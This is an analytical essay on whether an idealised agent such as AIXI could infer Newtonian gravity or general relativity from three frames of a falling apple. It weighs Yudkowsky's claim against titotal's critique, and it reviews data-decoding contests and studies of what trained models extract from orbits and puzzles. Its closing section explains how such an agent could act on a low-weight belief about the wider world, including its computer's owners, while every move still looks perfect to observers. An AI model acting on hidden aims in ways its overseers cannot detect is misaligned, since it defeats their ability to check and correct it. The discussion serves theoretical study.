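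2. General relativity has a weight worth acting on. An agent that maximises expected reward should prepare for a one-in-a-million theory if preparing is cheap and the theory would make a big difference. A theory can be 20 bits behind the leader and still meet this standard, but not 500 bits behind.
3. General relativity is near the top of the list, with few or no theories ahead of it.

Yudkowsky's wording suggests that the agent would give general relativity enough probability to act on and would rank Newtonian gravity near the top. titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, reads him roughly this way in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a critique from April 2023. He takes the claim to be that Newtonian gravity would be near the top after three frames, and that general relativity would have a decently high probability after one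 frame of an apple and one of grass. He allows that "invent" might mean only that the agent writes the equations down while playing with mathematics. But he says that a monkey at a typewriter could do that too, and that the test is whether the agent could achieve anything with what it learned from the frames.

A commenter pointed out that even the most probable theory can have a very small probability if it has enough rivals.

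### What three frames record about a fall

Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers a millimetre. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the distances the apple has fallen in the three frames, then

$$x_3-2x_2+x_1=g\,(\Delta t)^2=9.8\times\left(\tfrac{1}{30}\right)^2\approx 0.011\ \text{m}$$

Gravity therefore puts the apple about 11 pixels below where steady motion would have taken it. Software that can locate the apple to a tenth of a pixel could easily measure this. But three frames give only one measurement of acceleration, and some constant acceleration fits any three positions perfectly, so testing whether the acceleration is constant requires at least a fourth frame.

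Specifying the apple's height to a tenth of a pixel takes about 12 bits in a picture 480 pixels high. With a rule of constant acceleration, the agent no longer needs those bits for the third frame, but it has to specify the acceleration, which takes about as many. The rule therefore starts to save bits at the fourth frame. An apple dropped from the top of the picture leaves it after about ten frames, so the rule can save at most about 85 bits over the whole drop, plus a few more if the apple turns as it falls. That may be enough to establish constant acceleration as a rule, but it is tiny compared with the seven million bits in each uncompressed frame.

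The agent also doesn't know how large a pixel is or how much time passes between frames, so it can't convert an acceleration of 11 pixels per frame per frame into 9.8 metres per second per second without learning the scale from something else.

titotal is more generous than this. He assumes that the agent can decode the image format, which he doesn't take for granted. He then describes how two frames could reveal a solid object. If the apple has turned slightly, marks near its centre have moved further across the picture than marks near its edge, some marks have vanished on one side, and new ones have appeared on the other. A ball in three dimensions would explain all of this. He expects the agent to become confident of constant acceleration over the next few frames and to learn less and less from the rest.

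### From constant acceleration to attraction

Newton's law of gravity is much more general than the fact that apples accelerate downwards. Under it, every mass attracts every other with a force $F=Gm_1m_2/r^2$, where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. titotal imagines a webcam pointed at two falling apples. The apples speed up at the same rate in the same direction and don't visibly approach each other. He argues that this would look like evidence against Newton to an agent that knew nothing about the Earth.

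Some of his figures are wrong. For two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, he gets the force about right, at around $2\times10^{-12}$ newtons, but then gives the same number for the acceleration without dividing by the mass. The table shows what follows from the correction, along with his figure for Mercury. (Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity explains the difference. Urbain Le Verrier's first estimate, in 1859, was 38 arcseconds a century.)

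| | titotal's figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Acceleration of each apple towards the other | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance each apple moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until the apples meet, with no other forces | 5 days | about 30 hours |
| Mercury's unexplained motion per century | 38 arcseconds | 43 arcseconds |

None of this changes his conclusion. Between the first frame and the third, the attraction moves each apple by about $6\times10^{-14}$ metres, and a pixel is more than ten billion times as large. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, seven billion times the attraction, and might even push the apples together. As titotal says, nobody does an experiment like Henry Cavendish's by accident. To measure the attraction between lead balls in the 1790s, Cavendish needed a weight of about 160 kg, a delicate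 torsion balance and a case to keep out draughts.

Still, the frames are at most weak evidence against Newton, because they rule out only those versions of his law in which apples attract each other strongly enough to see. If an agent had spread its belief about the strength of the attraction evenly over 60 orders of magnitude, and the frames ruled out the strongest 30, the hypothesis that apples attract each other would lose one bit of support.

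For attraction to explain the fall, there must be something very heavy below the picture. titotal calculates that it would have to be some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view, with its centre millions of times further away, and he thinks Ockham's razor counts heavily against such an object. Under the universal prior, this particular argument is weak. The prior penalises long descriptions, but a large number can have a short description. "Ten to the power of 25" takes perhaps ten or twenty bits, and a rough distance takes about as many, so an unseen planet's mass and distance add little to the length of a hypothesis.

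His conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. Adding the planet doesn't improve the predictions. Suppose the law of attraction and the planet together take 50 more bits to describe than the rule "everything accelerates downwards at this rate". Both predict the same pixels, so the extra length saves no bits, and Newton's theory starts at odds of about 1 to $10^{15}$ against the simpler rule and stays there however many apples fall. titotal lists several other rivals. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, objects might have a hidden property like electric charge, or they might simply accelerate until something stops them.

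In 1907, Einstein noticed that somebody in a closed, accelerating box would see objects fall just as they do on Earth, and he made this equivalence the starting point for general relativity. So an agent that took titotal's spaceship seriously as a rival explanation would already have one of the theory's main ideas. But Einstein took another eight years to reach his equations, even though he already knew about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light.

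### Laws that predict the same pixels

If the agent accepted that masses attract each other, it would still have to find out how the force depends on distance. titotal asked why it should choose $1/r^2$ over $1/r^3$, $1/\log r$ or no dependence at all. A commenter replied that $1/r^2$ is a natural choice in a world with three dimensions. An influence that spreads out evenly from a point covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. titotal agreed that this would make the law worth considering, but asked where three frames show the force varying with distance at all.

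Three frames of a falling apple do not reveal the laws of gravity. An apple that falls one metre gets closer to the centre of the Earth by about one part in six million. Its acceleration increases by 0.00003 per cent under an inverse-square law and by 0.00005 per cent under an inverse-cube law. Between two frames, that difference would change the apple's position by about two millionths of a pixel.

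Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity are even harder to tell apart. Near the Earth, relativity changes the acceleration of a slow object by roughly one part in a billion, which moves the apple by less than a tenth of the width of an atom between frames. Suppose general relativity takes 100 more bits to state than Newton's law. With the apple's position measured to a tenth of a pixel, the agent would need more than 20 million years of continuous video of falling apples to make up for those extra bits. Even that is an underestimate, because the agent could get the same effect by slightly adjusting the strength of gravity in Newton's law. Astronomers separated the two theories by observing Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight that passes close to the Sun, which is 1.75 arcseconds, or about 0.0005 degrees.

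The blade of grass poses a similar problem. From a still picture of its curve, the agent can infer which way is down and the ratio of the blade's weight to its stiffness, but it can't separate the quantities in that ratio. A blade twice as heavy and twice as stiff would bend into the same curve, and so would a blade with the original mass and twice the stiffness on a planet with twice the gravity. titotal adds that the stiffness comes from structures inside the plant's cells, which a webcam can't show.

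### An apple that never fell

titotal's post includes a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, and he invites readers to think about how an agent could get from them to general relativity. Near the end he reveals that both are computer graphics. The apple comes from an animated video and the grass from a project in Blender, a free 3D graphics program, and neither involved any code for Newtonian gravity or general relativity. One reader had already started on a serious answer, working through the colour channels, the light source and the drops of water on the apple, before reaching that part.

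The trick shows that pictures can look convincing without containing any information about gravity. It doesn't show that a real photograph lacks such information, and a defender of Yudkowsky could reasonably ask to see the experiment done with one. But titotal has a broader point, which is that an agent that knows nothing can't assume it is looking at a real apple. If it is in a simulation, the simulators would probably have used the simplest physics that worked.

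Commenters disagreed about how simple that would be. One argued that a world with purely Newtonian physics couldn't contain apples, because apples depend on chemistry, and chemistry depends on quantum mechanics. titotal answered that his own apple, made in Blender, had needed neither. Another commenter replied that Blender is far more complicated than the laws of physics. That is probably true of Blender as a whole, which has to be able to draw almost anything, but the agent only needs a program that draws these frames. That program can leave out the menus, the file formats and every object that doesn't appear.

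Simulators would avoid slow programs, but the universal prior favours short programs regardless of how long they take to run. The argument from lazy simulators therefore applies to AIXI only to the extent that fast rules are also short. The rule for a falling apple is both, since one line of code can add a constant to the speed at every step.

### Is relativity a short program?

Yudkowsky's defenders rely heavily on how compact physics is. His *Complexity and Intelligence* puts the complexity of the universe and everything that ever happens in it at "500 bits, or whatever the size of the true laws of physics" turns out to be. Hutter's figure of 16,000 bits is 32 times as large. Both are guesses, but a theory of either size would take up only a small fraction of the data in one photograph.

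One commenter went further and suggested that general relativity might be as simple as Newton's theory, or simpler. Einstein's field equations take up a single line:

$$R_{\mu\nu}-\tfrac12 R\,g_{\mu\nu}+\Lambda g_{\mu\nu}=\kappa T_{\mu\nu}$$

The left side describes how space and time curve, and the right side describes the matter and energy present. The commenter argued that people find this harder than Newton's law partly because they learn flat geometry first and don't count it as part of that law's complexity. A mind equally familiar with curved geometry might count the symbols in each theory differently.

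titotal replied that Newton's law still has far fewer symbols, and that Einstein's equations become ugly once you expand them. Anybody simulating an apple in a room would use neither theory and just write F = mg, where g is a constant. The commenter answered that this confuses the shortest description of a law with the quickest way to calculate its results.

Under the universal prior, each of them is partly right. The prior doesn't penalize slow calculation, but it measures complete programs that print the agent's inputs, and such a program is longer than the one-line equation it uses. It has to define all those symbols, each of which stands for a long expression, and include a method of solving the equations, though that method can be crude and extremely slow. Neither of them counted the bits, so "comparably simple" could mean a gap of 10 bits or of 1,000. The difference matters a great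 deal when the frames provide no evidence to offset it.

They came closer to agreement on a conditional version. titotal accepted that general relativity could be the simpler theory for somebody who knew everything Einstein knew, including the laws of electromagnetism and the evidence that light always travels at the same speed. The commenter noted that general relativity is also a natural addition to quantum field theory, the framework behind modern particle physics. So the extra length of general relativity may be small, or even negative, in a program that already contains the rest of physics, but nothing offsets it in a program that contains only a falling apple. The commenter never defended the three-frame claim itself, and said it might well be an overstatement.

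### Light, shadow and texture

If general relativity depends on the rest of physics for its weight, the agent needs evidence for the rest of physics, and the fall provides little. Commenters under *That Alien Message* had noticed this years before titotal wrote. One spent five minutes listing what a video of a falling rock might reveal: the density of the air, the chemistry of the rock, the spectrum of the light source, the construction of the camera from its lens flares, and the kind of colour vision the camera's makers have. Another, writing much later, suggested how an agent could infer fundamental physics from pictures. Drops of water bend light, and a blue sky and white clouds scatter it in ways that depend on the size of the particles. An agent that guessed the right symmetries could use these effects to work out electromagnetism and relativity.

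Other readers made the practical objection that a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue, and discards the rest of the spectrum. titotal makes the same point against the suggestion that the agent could discover quantum physics from the colour of hot objects, as physicists did around 1900. Those physicists had full spectra at known temperatures, whereas the agent has three numbers and doesn't know what temperature is. To recognise a mineral by its colour, the agent would have to calculate the colours of minerals from first principles. AIXI could do any such calculation, but it would first have to know which laws and constants to use.

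For an unlimited agent, the more basic difficulty is that simpler rules would predict the same pixels here too. A program that draws a drop of water must include how strongly water bends light, and the number for this, 1.33, takes about ten bits to write. A program that simulates atoms could derive the number and save those ten bits. In the earlier example, which used an invented figure of 50,000 bits for the read-out rule, a program for a universe with a camera in it was 64,000 bits longer than one that models only neighbouring pixels. At ten bits per constant, deriving constants from physics would make up that difference only if the picture depended on at least 6,400 separate constants.

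A physical universe could also explain more than constants. It would make the shapes of apples and leaves likely, just as it gives good probabilities for the contents of a room, while a drawing program would need its own statistics for those shapes. The physical universe could save many more bits on a picture of a cluttered garden than on one of an apple against a white wall.

A second argument in the comments was that a photograph contains more than enough data, since it holds a couple of megabytes and the basic laws of physics take up less than a kilobyte. Another commenter replied that the read-out rule, which connects the laws to the photograph, would be much longer than the laws themselves. The original commenter thought a megabyte would be enough for it.

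That concession is larger than it looks. A megabyte is about eight million bits. Suppose the first frame compresses to a million bits with a good statistical model, and the other two, which mostly repeat it, add 100,000 each. The agent can then describe all three frames in 1.2 million bits without any universe. A hypothesis that starts eight million bits behind can't make that up even if it predicts every pixel perfectly, because it can't save more bits than there are. If the read-out rule takes 50,000 bits instead, the universe has to save about 5 per cent of the total, which is at least conceivable. (Part of every photograph is random noise from the sensor, and no theory can save those bits.)

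### What each side has shown

An ideal agent would have general relativity among its hypotheses before it saw the first frame, so Yudkowsky is right that it would have it by the third. He is also right that the laws of physics take fewer bits to describe than a photograph, so the amount of data in the frames is no obstacle. But neither point is a reason for the agent to give the theory much weight.

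titotal's argument succeeds against the idea that Newton's or Einstein's theory would be near the top because of how the apple falls. A constant downward acceleration takes fewer bits than either and predicts every pixel as well. This doesn't depend much on the reference machine. A machine could make Newton's law 50 bits shorter than the constant rule, but somebody would have had to build physics into it.

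He hasn't shown that the weight of general relativity must be negligible. That weight depends on what the frames show besides the fall, and it is the product of two factors. The first is the share of belief that goes to programs containing something like our physics, and the second is the share of those programs that use Einstein's theory of gravity. If general relativity adds ten bits to such programs, the second factor is about a thousandth, and watching apples fall can't change it. The first factor could be close to one or practically zero. With read-out rules of 50,000 bits and a rich enough scene, a program that simulates a universe might have the most weight after a few frames. With read-out rules of a million bits or more, it would have almost no chance of that. For an apple in front of a plain background, a small program with solid shapes, a lamp and a constant acceleration seems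 by far the most likely to have the most weight, and general relativity would then be thousands of bits behind it.

Pearson, a reader of *That Alien Message*, proposed building AIXItl, Hutter's cut-down version of AIXI, and giving it three frames of a falling object to see whether it would produce general relativity. Yudkowsky replied that anyone with an AI capable of this has either already made it safe or doomed humanity. Pearson said he had meant only a limited form of Solomonoff induction, without a full AI. Neither version would have worked, because even with programs limited to 500 bits, AIXItl's computing time would include a factor of about $10^{150}$.

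Two smaller projects would tell us more. In the first, somebody could write the shortest program they can find for each theory of gravity, together with a read-out rule that locates a camera in a simulated world. The results would only be upper limits, since a shorter program might always exist, but they would replace guesses that now range from thousands of bits to millions. In the second, somebody could take three raw frames from a real camera and compress them twice, first with the best available statistical model and then with a model that adds solid objects, light sources and motion. The bits remaining after the second compression, minus those due to sensor noise, would be the most that any deeper physics could save. If that were less than the length of the read-out rule, Yudkowsky's claim would be false for those frames.

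titotal doesn't think his conclusion should reassure anyone about real AI systems, which will have far more to go on than two or three pictures. The lesson he draws is that some conclusions need particular observations, and that intelligence can't replace them. Newton's own check of the inverse-square law is a good example. He compared the fall of objects on Earth with the motion of the Moon, which is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre and accelerates towards it about 3,600 times less. For that he needed the length of the month, the distance to the Moon and the size of the Earth, and three frames of an apple cover a fifteenth of a second.

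## What people and trained models have recovered from small data sets

AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it draws every conclusion its record supports. People and trained models have limited computing power and can miss a rule even when the data determine it. If they fail to find a rule, the data may be insufficient or the learner may have missed it. Contests and experiments in which somebody already knows the right answer make it easier to tell which.

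### What the data contain and what a learner can extract

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, uses "maximum inference" to mean everything that follows from a set of data. If somebody says they have three siblings, and that the first is male and the second female, no amount of intelligence will reveal the sex of the third. The essayist thinks three frames of a falling apple also contain too little information to determine the law of gravity, and doubts that any superintelligence could infer the law even if they contained enough.

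The essay compares this to finding the shortest route through a list of cities. A map contains everything needed for the answer, but there are about $10^{372}$ possible routes through 200 cities. People have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities, using methods that rule out enormous groups of routes at once. The essay's claim that solving the problem for a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifespan of the universe is true of trying every route, but not of these methods. Counting the possibilities can therefore make a problem look much harder than it is.

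The essay's main argument, which is more general, is that any conclusion takes some minimum number of steps to reach, so a system that seems to skip steps must have started with some of the work already done. On this view, a built-in tendency to favour the right hypotheses is a form of knowledge. As an extreme example, a network whose random starting weights happened to match those of a fully trained network would contain the same knowledge without having learned anything. A reference machine that can encode the laws of physics in a short program gives AIXI the same kind of head start.

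Readers raised two objections. One reader said that the program AlphaZero could teach itself superhuman chess in an afternoon from the rules alone, but conceded that it generated a huge amount of data by playing against itself. The rules of chess determine which moves are best, so AlphaZero used computation to work out what its small input already implied.

The other objection was that human DNA takes up less than a gigabyte, which seems to limit how much people can know at birth. Others replied that a cell also needs a lot of machinery to turn DNA into a person. But the DNA alone comes to about six billion bits, while Hutter guessed that the known laws of physics take 16,000. That leaves plenty of room for built-in knowledge, so a child's ability to learn from a few examples isn't evidence that a learner without any could do the same.

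Real learners can also use extra data to save computing time. A commenter on *Deriving Our World From Small Datasets* points out that running the shortest description of the universe would take too much computation. Longer programs can be much faster, but a learner needs more data to find them. The commenter's example is GPT-3, an early large language model, which needed hundreds of gigabytes of text to make the computation feasible. The post's author replied that a search doesn't have to be exhaustive or look for the shortest program. People train neural networks this way, but doing so gives up the guarantees of the universal prior.

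### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing time can find. They start with the two-part description of data from the minimum description length principle, but allow only programs that finish within a time limit T. For data X, the best program is

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\left\{\,|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

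where |P| is the program's length in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data that might occur. The length of $P^*$ is the epiplexity. The second term, for the same program, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this learner.

The time limit can completely change what a learner finds.

| Data | With unlimited time | With limited time |
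|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | No pattern | No pattern |
| 0101… | A short rule | The same short rule |
| Output of a secure random-number generator | The generator's code and its starting value | No pattern |
| A long run of the Game of Life | The rules and the starting grid | Recurring objects and how they move |

Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator turns a 128-bit starting value into a million bits. AIXI could describe them with the generator's code and the starting value. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a learner whose computing time grows only as a fixed power of the data's length, the data would contain nearly a million bits of noise and almost no structure. Their proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

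In the Game of Life, an observer with unlimited computing power can compute every cell from the rules, but a limited observer does better by learning which shapes survive, move or collide. Describing those shapes may take a longer program than the rules themselves, so the limited observer may have to learn more than was needed to generate the data.

Epiplexity usually grows with the size of the data set, because more data can justify a longer program. In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training a neural network and adding up how far its prediction error is above its final level at each step of training. The estimate applies to that kind of network, not to all possible programs. They warn that a data set with high epiplexity may not help with a particular new task.

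### A short program recovered in two days

In the summer of 2022, a forum member turned the premise of *That Alien Message* into a contest. Readers received a binary file and a cover story about a friend at NASA. They had two weeks to describe the process that had generated the file, and they could work together. Within two days, one of them posted a short program that reproduced the file exactly.

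The file contained 2,095 numbers, each written in 64 bits. The program builds a list that starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. It works along the list from the beginning, reading two neighbouring numbers, x and y, at each step.

- If either is more than 2 in size, the program adds x/2 to the end of the list and moves forward one place.
- Otherwise it adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x, and moves forward two places.

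The first pair, 1.3 and 2.1, gives 0.65. The next pair, 2.1 and −0.5, gives 1.05. Then −0.5 and 0.65 give 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

The readers' first breakthrough came when they tried the standard computer format for decimal numbers. All the values then fell between −4 and 4.2, whereas a wrong reading would probably have scattered them over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Each discovery made the next easier. Many early values were short decimals, pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15 suggested subtraction, and some numbers were exactly half of an earlier one.

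The winning program is about 300 characters long, or 2,400 bits, while the file is 134,080 bits. A reduction that large leaves little doubt about the rule, even after allowing for a different choice of reference machine. But the readers started with a favourable machine, since they knew the number format and their programming language included the arithmetic. The contest's organiser later regretted using such a familiar format. He also suspected that the story about aliens had made some people reject the correct interpretation despite the evidence.

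The file was also easier than a message about a real world because it recorded every step of the process that produced it. The world it described consisted entirely of the rule and the starting numbers. The organiser suggested that harder contests should instead contain only measurements from a larger system. As with any record, matching the file exactly did not establish what would have come after the last number.

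In a sequel, people had to find the short program that generated a much harder file. The organiser said they would be shocked if anyone solved it, and that part of the point was to show how badly people do at inferring even fairly simple programs. The earlier file had been too easy because each number depended in a simple way on two earlier ones, so people could confirm part of the rule before they knew the rest. AIXI doesn't need such clues, so it could easily solve a contest built on a secure random-number generator, even if the contest were practically impossible for people.

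### Structure without meaning

The contests grew out of an argument about unknown files. One forum member thought that a modern camera image contains a surprising amount of easily decoded information. They offered to take any file of more than a million bytes that an ordinary compression tool could cut in half, as long as no known tool could cut it to a tenth. They expected to write a better compressor for it, whose code would reveal a lot about how the data were organised.

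Another member replied that the organisation of data is different from its meaning, using the example of a megabyte of telemetry, the readings a machine's sensors send out. Someone studying it might notice a slowly changing four-byte value every 20 bytes and use that pattern to compress the file. But the value could be a temperature, a time, or a pressure in any of several units. It could also be a raw voltage count that can be converted to a temperature only with the calibration table for a particular sensor.

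This seems right, because different meanings can produce exactly the same bits, and more readings of the same kind won't show which one is correct. Outside knowledge sometimes helps, as when someone who knows about the Earth's atmosphere guesses that a value hovering around 1,013 might be air pressure in millibars. The sceptic said that engineers usually solve the problem by interacting with the machine, for example by changing one setting and seeing which bytes change.

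The sceptic also argued that there are too many possible formats to try. A 64-bit pixel can be divided into three colour values in 1,953 ways if their sizes can vary, and into five in 595,665 ways. Someone decoding the file would also have to guess the width of the picture and the length of any header, which multiplies the possibilities. The sceptic then made a file for a third contest, using an invented transmission format with seven-bit groups, each containing six bits of data and one for catching errors. The file also had headers, 24-bit brightness values, a grid of coloured sensors like a camera's, and some added noise.

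A participant found a recognisable picture while still reading the bits in the wrong groups and skipping most of them, then worked out the error checks, the colour grid and the range of the noise. A partly correct reading already looked like a picture, so nobody had to search through all the formats. The sceptic's count of formats had overstated the difficulty, much as the number of possible routes overstates the difficulty of planning a route between the cities.

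The participant recovered a picture of a bismuth crystal but very little about the world that produced it. An image search found the original stock photograph, but that search used information from the internet, not just the file. The participant's best compressed version took 741,809 bytes.

| Part of the compressed version | Bytes |
|---|---:|
| Picture, using a general-purpose compressor | 276,554 |
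| Random noise | 465,255 |

It contained no model of a crystal. The participant thought a three-dimensional model might save space with dozens or hundreds of photographs from different angles, but not with one. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the earlier calculation, in which simple statistics about pixels were the better explanation of a few pictures.

AIXI would have compressed the noise further. Ordinary software had produced it, so a program containing the random-number generator and its starting value could replace about 3.7 million bits with perhaps a few thousand. The participant considered trying to crack the generator but felt this would be against the spirit of the contest. The strongest evidence in this "alien" file was about the software used to make it. The participant also noticed marks left by JPEG compression and signs that the original had only eight bits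 of brightness.

The contest didn't settle the argument about telemetry. The sceptic had first built a stream of readings from many imaginary sensors, but replaced it with a picture because anything else seemed too hard to tackle.

### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

A trained model can also predict well without finding the rule behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting suns. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. The training data came to 20 billion tokens, the network's units of input. On new solar systems, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

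Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned anything like gravity. They trained it a little further on 1 per cent of the true forces on planets in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of simulated galaxies gave five different formulas, all nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so distance had no effect. When a model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same method found Newton's law.

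Part of this test may be harder than it looks, because the force on a light planet is proportional to its mass, but its path hardly depends on that mass. Its positions therefore reveal very little about the mass, and even AIXI couldn't have worked it out from data that didn't contain it. That doesn't explain the strange formulas, though, because a good learner could still have found that the average force falls with the square of the distance. A short program had generated the orbits, and there was far more data than AIXI would need to find that program, so most of the failure seems to be due to the network.

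Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained networks on 20 million games, recorded only as lists of moves, and the networks' top choices were legal about 90 per cent of the time or more. When they trained a network further to draw the board, it often drew an incorrect board that allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. The network had apparently kept enough information to choose the next move but lost some of the rest. AIXI could treat two boards as equivalent only if they would lead to the same inputs for the rest of the game, whatever moves the players made.

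Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the problem with the orbits to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It never learned this very accurately. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added a little noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Their data were simpler, with a single planet, a fixed sun and one time interval between positions.

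They then varied how many past positions the network could use and measured how well they could read different quantities from its internal activity, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Past positions available | Match with force | Match with the shape of the ellipse |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given a long history of positions, the network seemed to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done. Given only two positions, it seemed to calculate the force, as Newton would. The version that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, because fitting a whole curve reduces the effect of noise.

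The prediction task helps explain why force appeared in the network when it was given two positions. Two positions give a planet's approximate velocity, and predicting the next position then requires only its acceleration. In these simulations, acceleration has the same size as force per unit of mass, so any network that predicted well would have to represent something close to that quantity. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two. They also had to know which quantity to look for, and the network did not produce an equation.

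For one planet and a fixed sun, Kepler's laws and Newton's predict the same positions forever. If AIXI's inputs could never include anything but those positions, it would treat the two as a single environment. Newton's law has an advantage only when the data or the questions include other situations, such as a third body or a falling apple.

### Puzzles solved by compression

ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver must work out the missing grid in another pair. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a small neural network that trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each puzzle took about 20 minutes on a single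 graphics card.

The idea, close to Solomonoff's, is to find the shortest program that prints every grid in the puzzle, with anything allowed in the blank one. If the grids all follow one rule, applying that rule to the blank should take fewer bits than making an exception. That search isn't feasible, so Liao and Gu use a fixed template. The program starts with random numbers, a network turns them into grids, and extra bits correct the remaining errors. Training then reduces the number of bits needed to specify the random numbers and the corrections.

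In one puzzle, light blue lines divide a grid into boxes, and the colour of each outer box depends on which side it is on.

- After 50 training steps, the network copied the blue lines into its answer.
- By step 150, it gave neighbouring squares similar colours.
- By step 350, it had put the right colours on the right sides, although its edges were untidy and the middle box confused it.
- By step 1,500, it made only occasional mistakes.

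Liao and Gu could then read the positions of the lines and a table of sides and colours from the compressed description. For this puzzle, CompressARC had found most of the rule in a form a person could recognise.

Liao and Gu built assumptions about the puzzles into the network, though, so it didn't start with anything like a universal prior. They designed it so that rotating, reflecting or recolouring a puzzle wouldn't change its probability. They also gave it operations that suit these puzzles, such as shifting a pattern by one square, and used the public training puzzles to help choose the design. The network can extend a pattern over a short distance but generally not over a long one.

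The template also stores 76,000 new network weights for each puzzle, but the quantity that Liao and Gu minimise includes only the random numbers and the corrections. The largest possible grid has 900 squares, and ten possible colours take about 3.3 bits per square, so that grid takes about 3,000 bits. Even at one bit each, the weights would take more space than most complete puzzles. CompressARC is therefore a loose approximation to finding the shortest program, and its success depends on its design as well as on compression.

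Liao and Gu's comparison with other methods shows how much the starting knowledge matters.

| Method | Training data | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---:|
| Standard image network | The puzzle itself | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | 20% |
| Exhaustive search through rules | None | 40% |
| HRM, a small reasoning network | Training and test puzzles | 40.3% |
| OpenAI's o3 | Internet-scale data | 87.5% |

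The results come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between scores don't mean much. The rule search had no training data, but someone had to choose the rules it tried. The standard image network had the same data as CompressARC and solved almost nothing. The two differed in both design and training method, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more.

### Learning quickly after learning a great deal

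ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark in the same series, replaces the still grids with interactive games. A player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

A model that did well at these games would be learning unfamiliar rules from a short period of play. But a large language model would already have trained on enormous amounts of other data. In AIXI's terms, it would resemble an agent with a very long record that has just received a few more observations. Its score would be evidence about how much existing knowledge helps with a new problem, but wouldn't show what a learner without that knowledge could infer.

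The same difficulty would arise in testing whether a language model could discover general relativity, because its training data describes the theory many times. A fairer test would use a model trained only on texts from before the discovery. The cut-off might be 1907, the year Einstein had his idea about the accelerating box. The experimenters would have to remove introductions and footnotes added later, since a single one could reveal the answer.

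If the model succeeded, it would have found a theory that people at the time didn't have, which would be impressive evidence of reasoning. But it would have started with Newton's laws, the equations of electromagnetism and decades of argument about Mercury's orbit. A few frames of a falling apple contain none of these, so the model's success wouldn't support the claim that a mind could infer relativity from those frames alone.

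## How AIXI would act when its data are few

AIXI doesn't pick the most probable explanation of its record and act on that. It takes an average over all of them. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible record, and AIXI compares policies by their expected reward in every surviving environment, weighted by how probable each environment is. In Leike's notation, with h for the record so far, the value of a policy π is

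$$V_\xi^\pi(h)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,V_\nu^\pi(h)$$

where w(ν|h) is the posterior weight of environment ν, and the last term is the reward that π can expect in ν from now on. AIXI follows the policy with the highest average.

That policy may not be the best in any single environment. Suppose an agent with one move left faces three doors and assigns half the weight to each of two environments. The left door gives a reward of 1 in one environment and nothing in the other, the right door does the reverse, and the middle door gives 0.6 in both. AIXI takes the middle door, although someone who knew which environment was real would never choose it.

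### A board game inside a larger world

Suppose AIXI has seen a few hundred chess moves, and two hypotheses fit them. The first is a game world that contains only chess, with a reward of 1 for a win. The second is a larger world that contains the same game, the computer that runs it and the computer's owners. The larger world takes 40 more bits to describe, so it has a weight of $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion, and the game world has the rest. The two hypotheses predict different results for a few unusual moves that AIXI has not yet seen.

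Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let there be $2^{20}$ steps left, which is about a million. If an unusual move costs d in the game world and gains D in the larger one, AIXI makes it when

$$2^{-40}D>(1-2^{-40})\,d$$

D can't exceed $2^{20}$, the total gained by getting a reward of 1 instead of 0 at every remaining step. So the larger world can change AIXI's choice only if d is less than about $2^{-20}$, or a millionth of a reward. A move that lowered the chance of winning by one percentage point would make d 0.01, about 10,000 times that limit.

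But if d is zero, any positive D is enough. Chess has many positions in which two moves force checkmate equally quickly, and the game world gives AIXI no reason to prefer either of them. AIXI would then choose between them based on the larger world, even if that world's weight were $2^{-1000}$.

Someone who knew only the leading hypothesis could therefore predict very well how much reward AIXI would earn, but not which of several equally good moves it would make. If the game world is the real one, AIXI's expected reward over all million steps will be within a millionth of what perfect play would earn. But a hundred positions with two equally good moves each allow $2^{100}$ sequences of choices, all of them perfect chess, so AIXI could be acting on a belief about the larger world without making a move that looked wrong.

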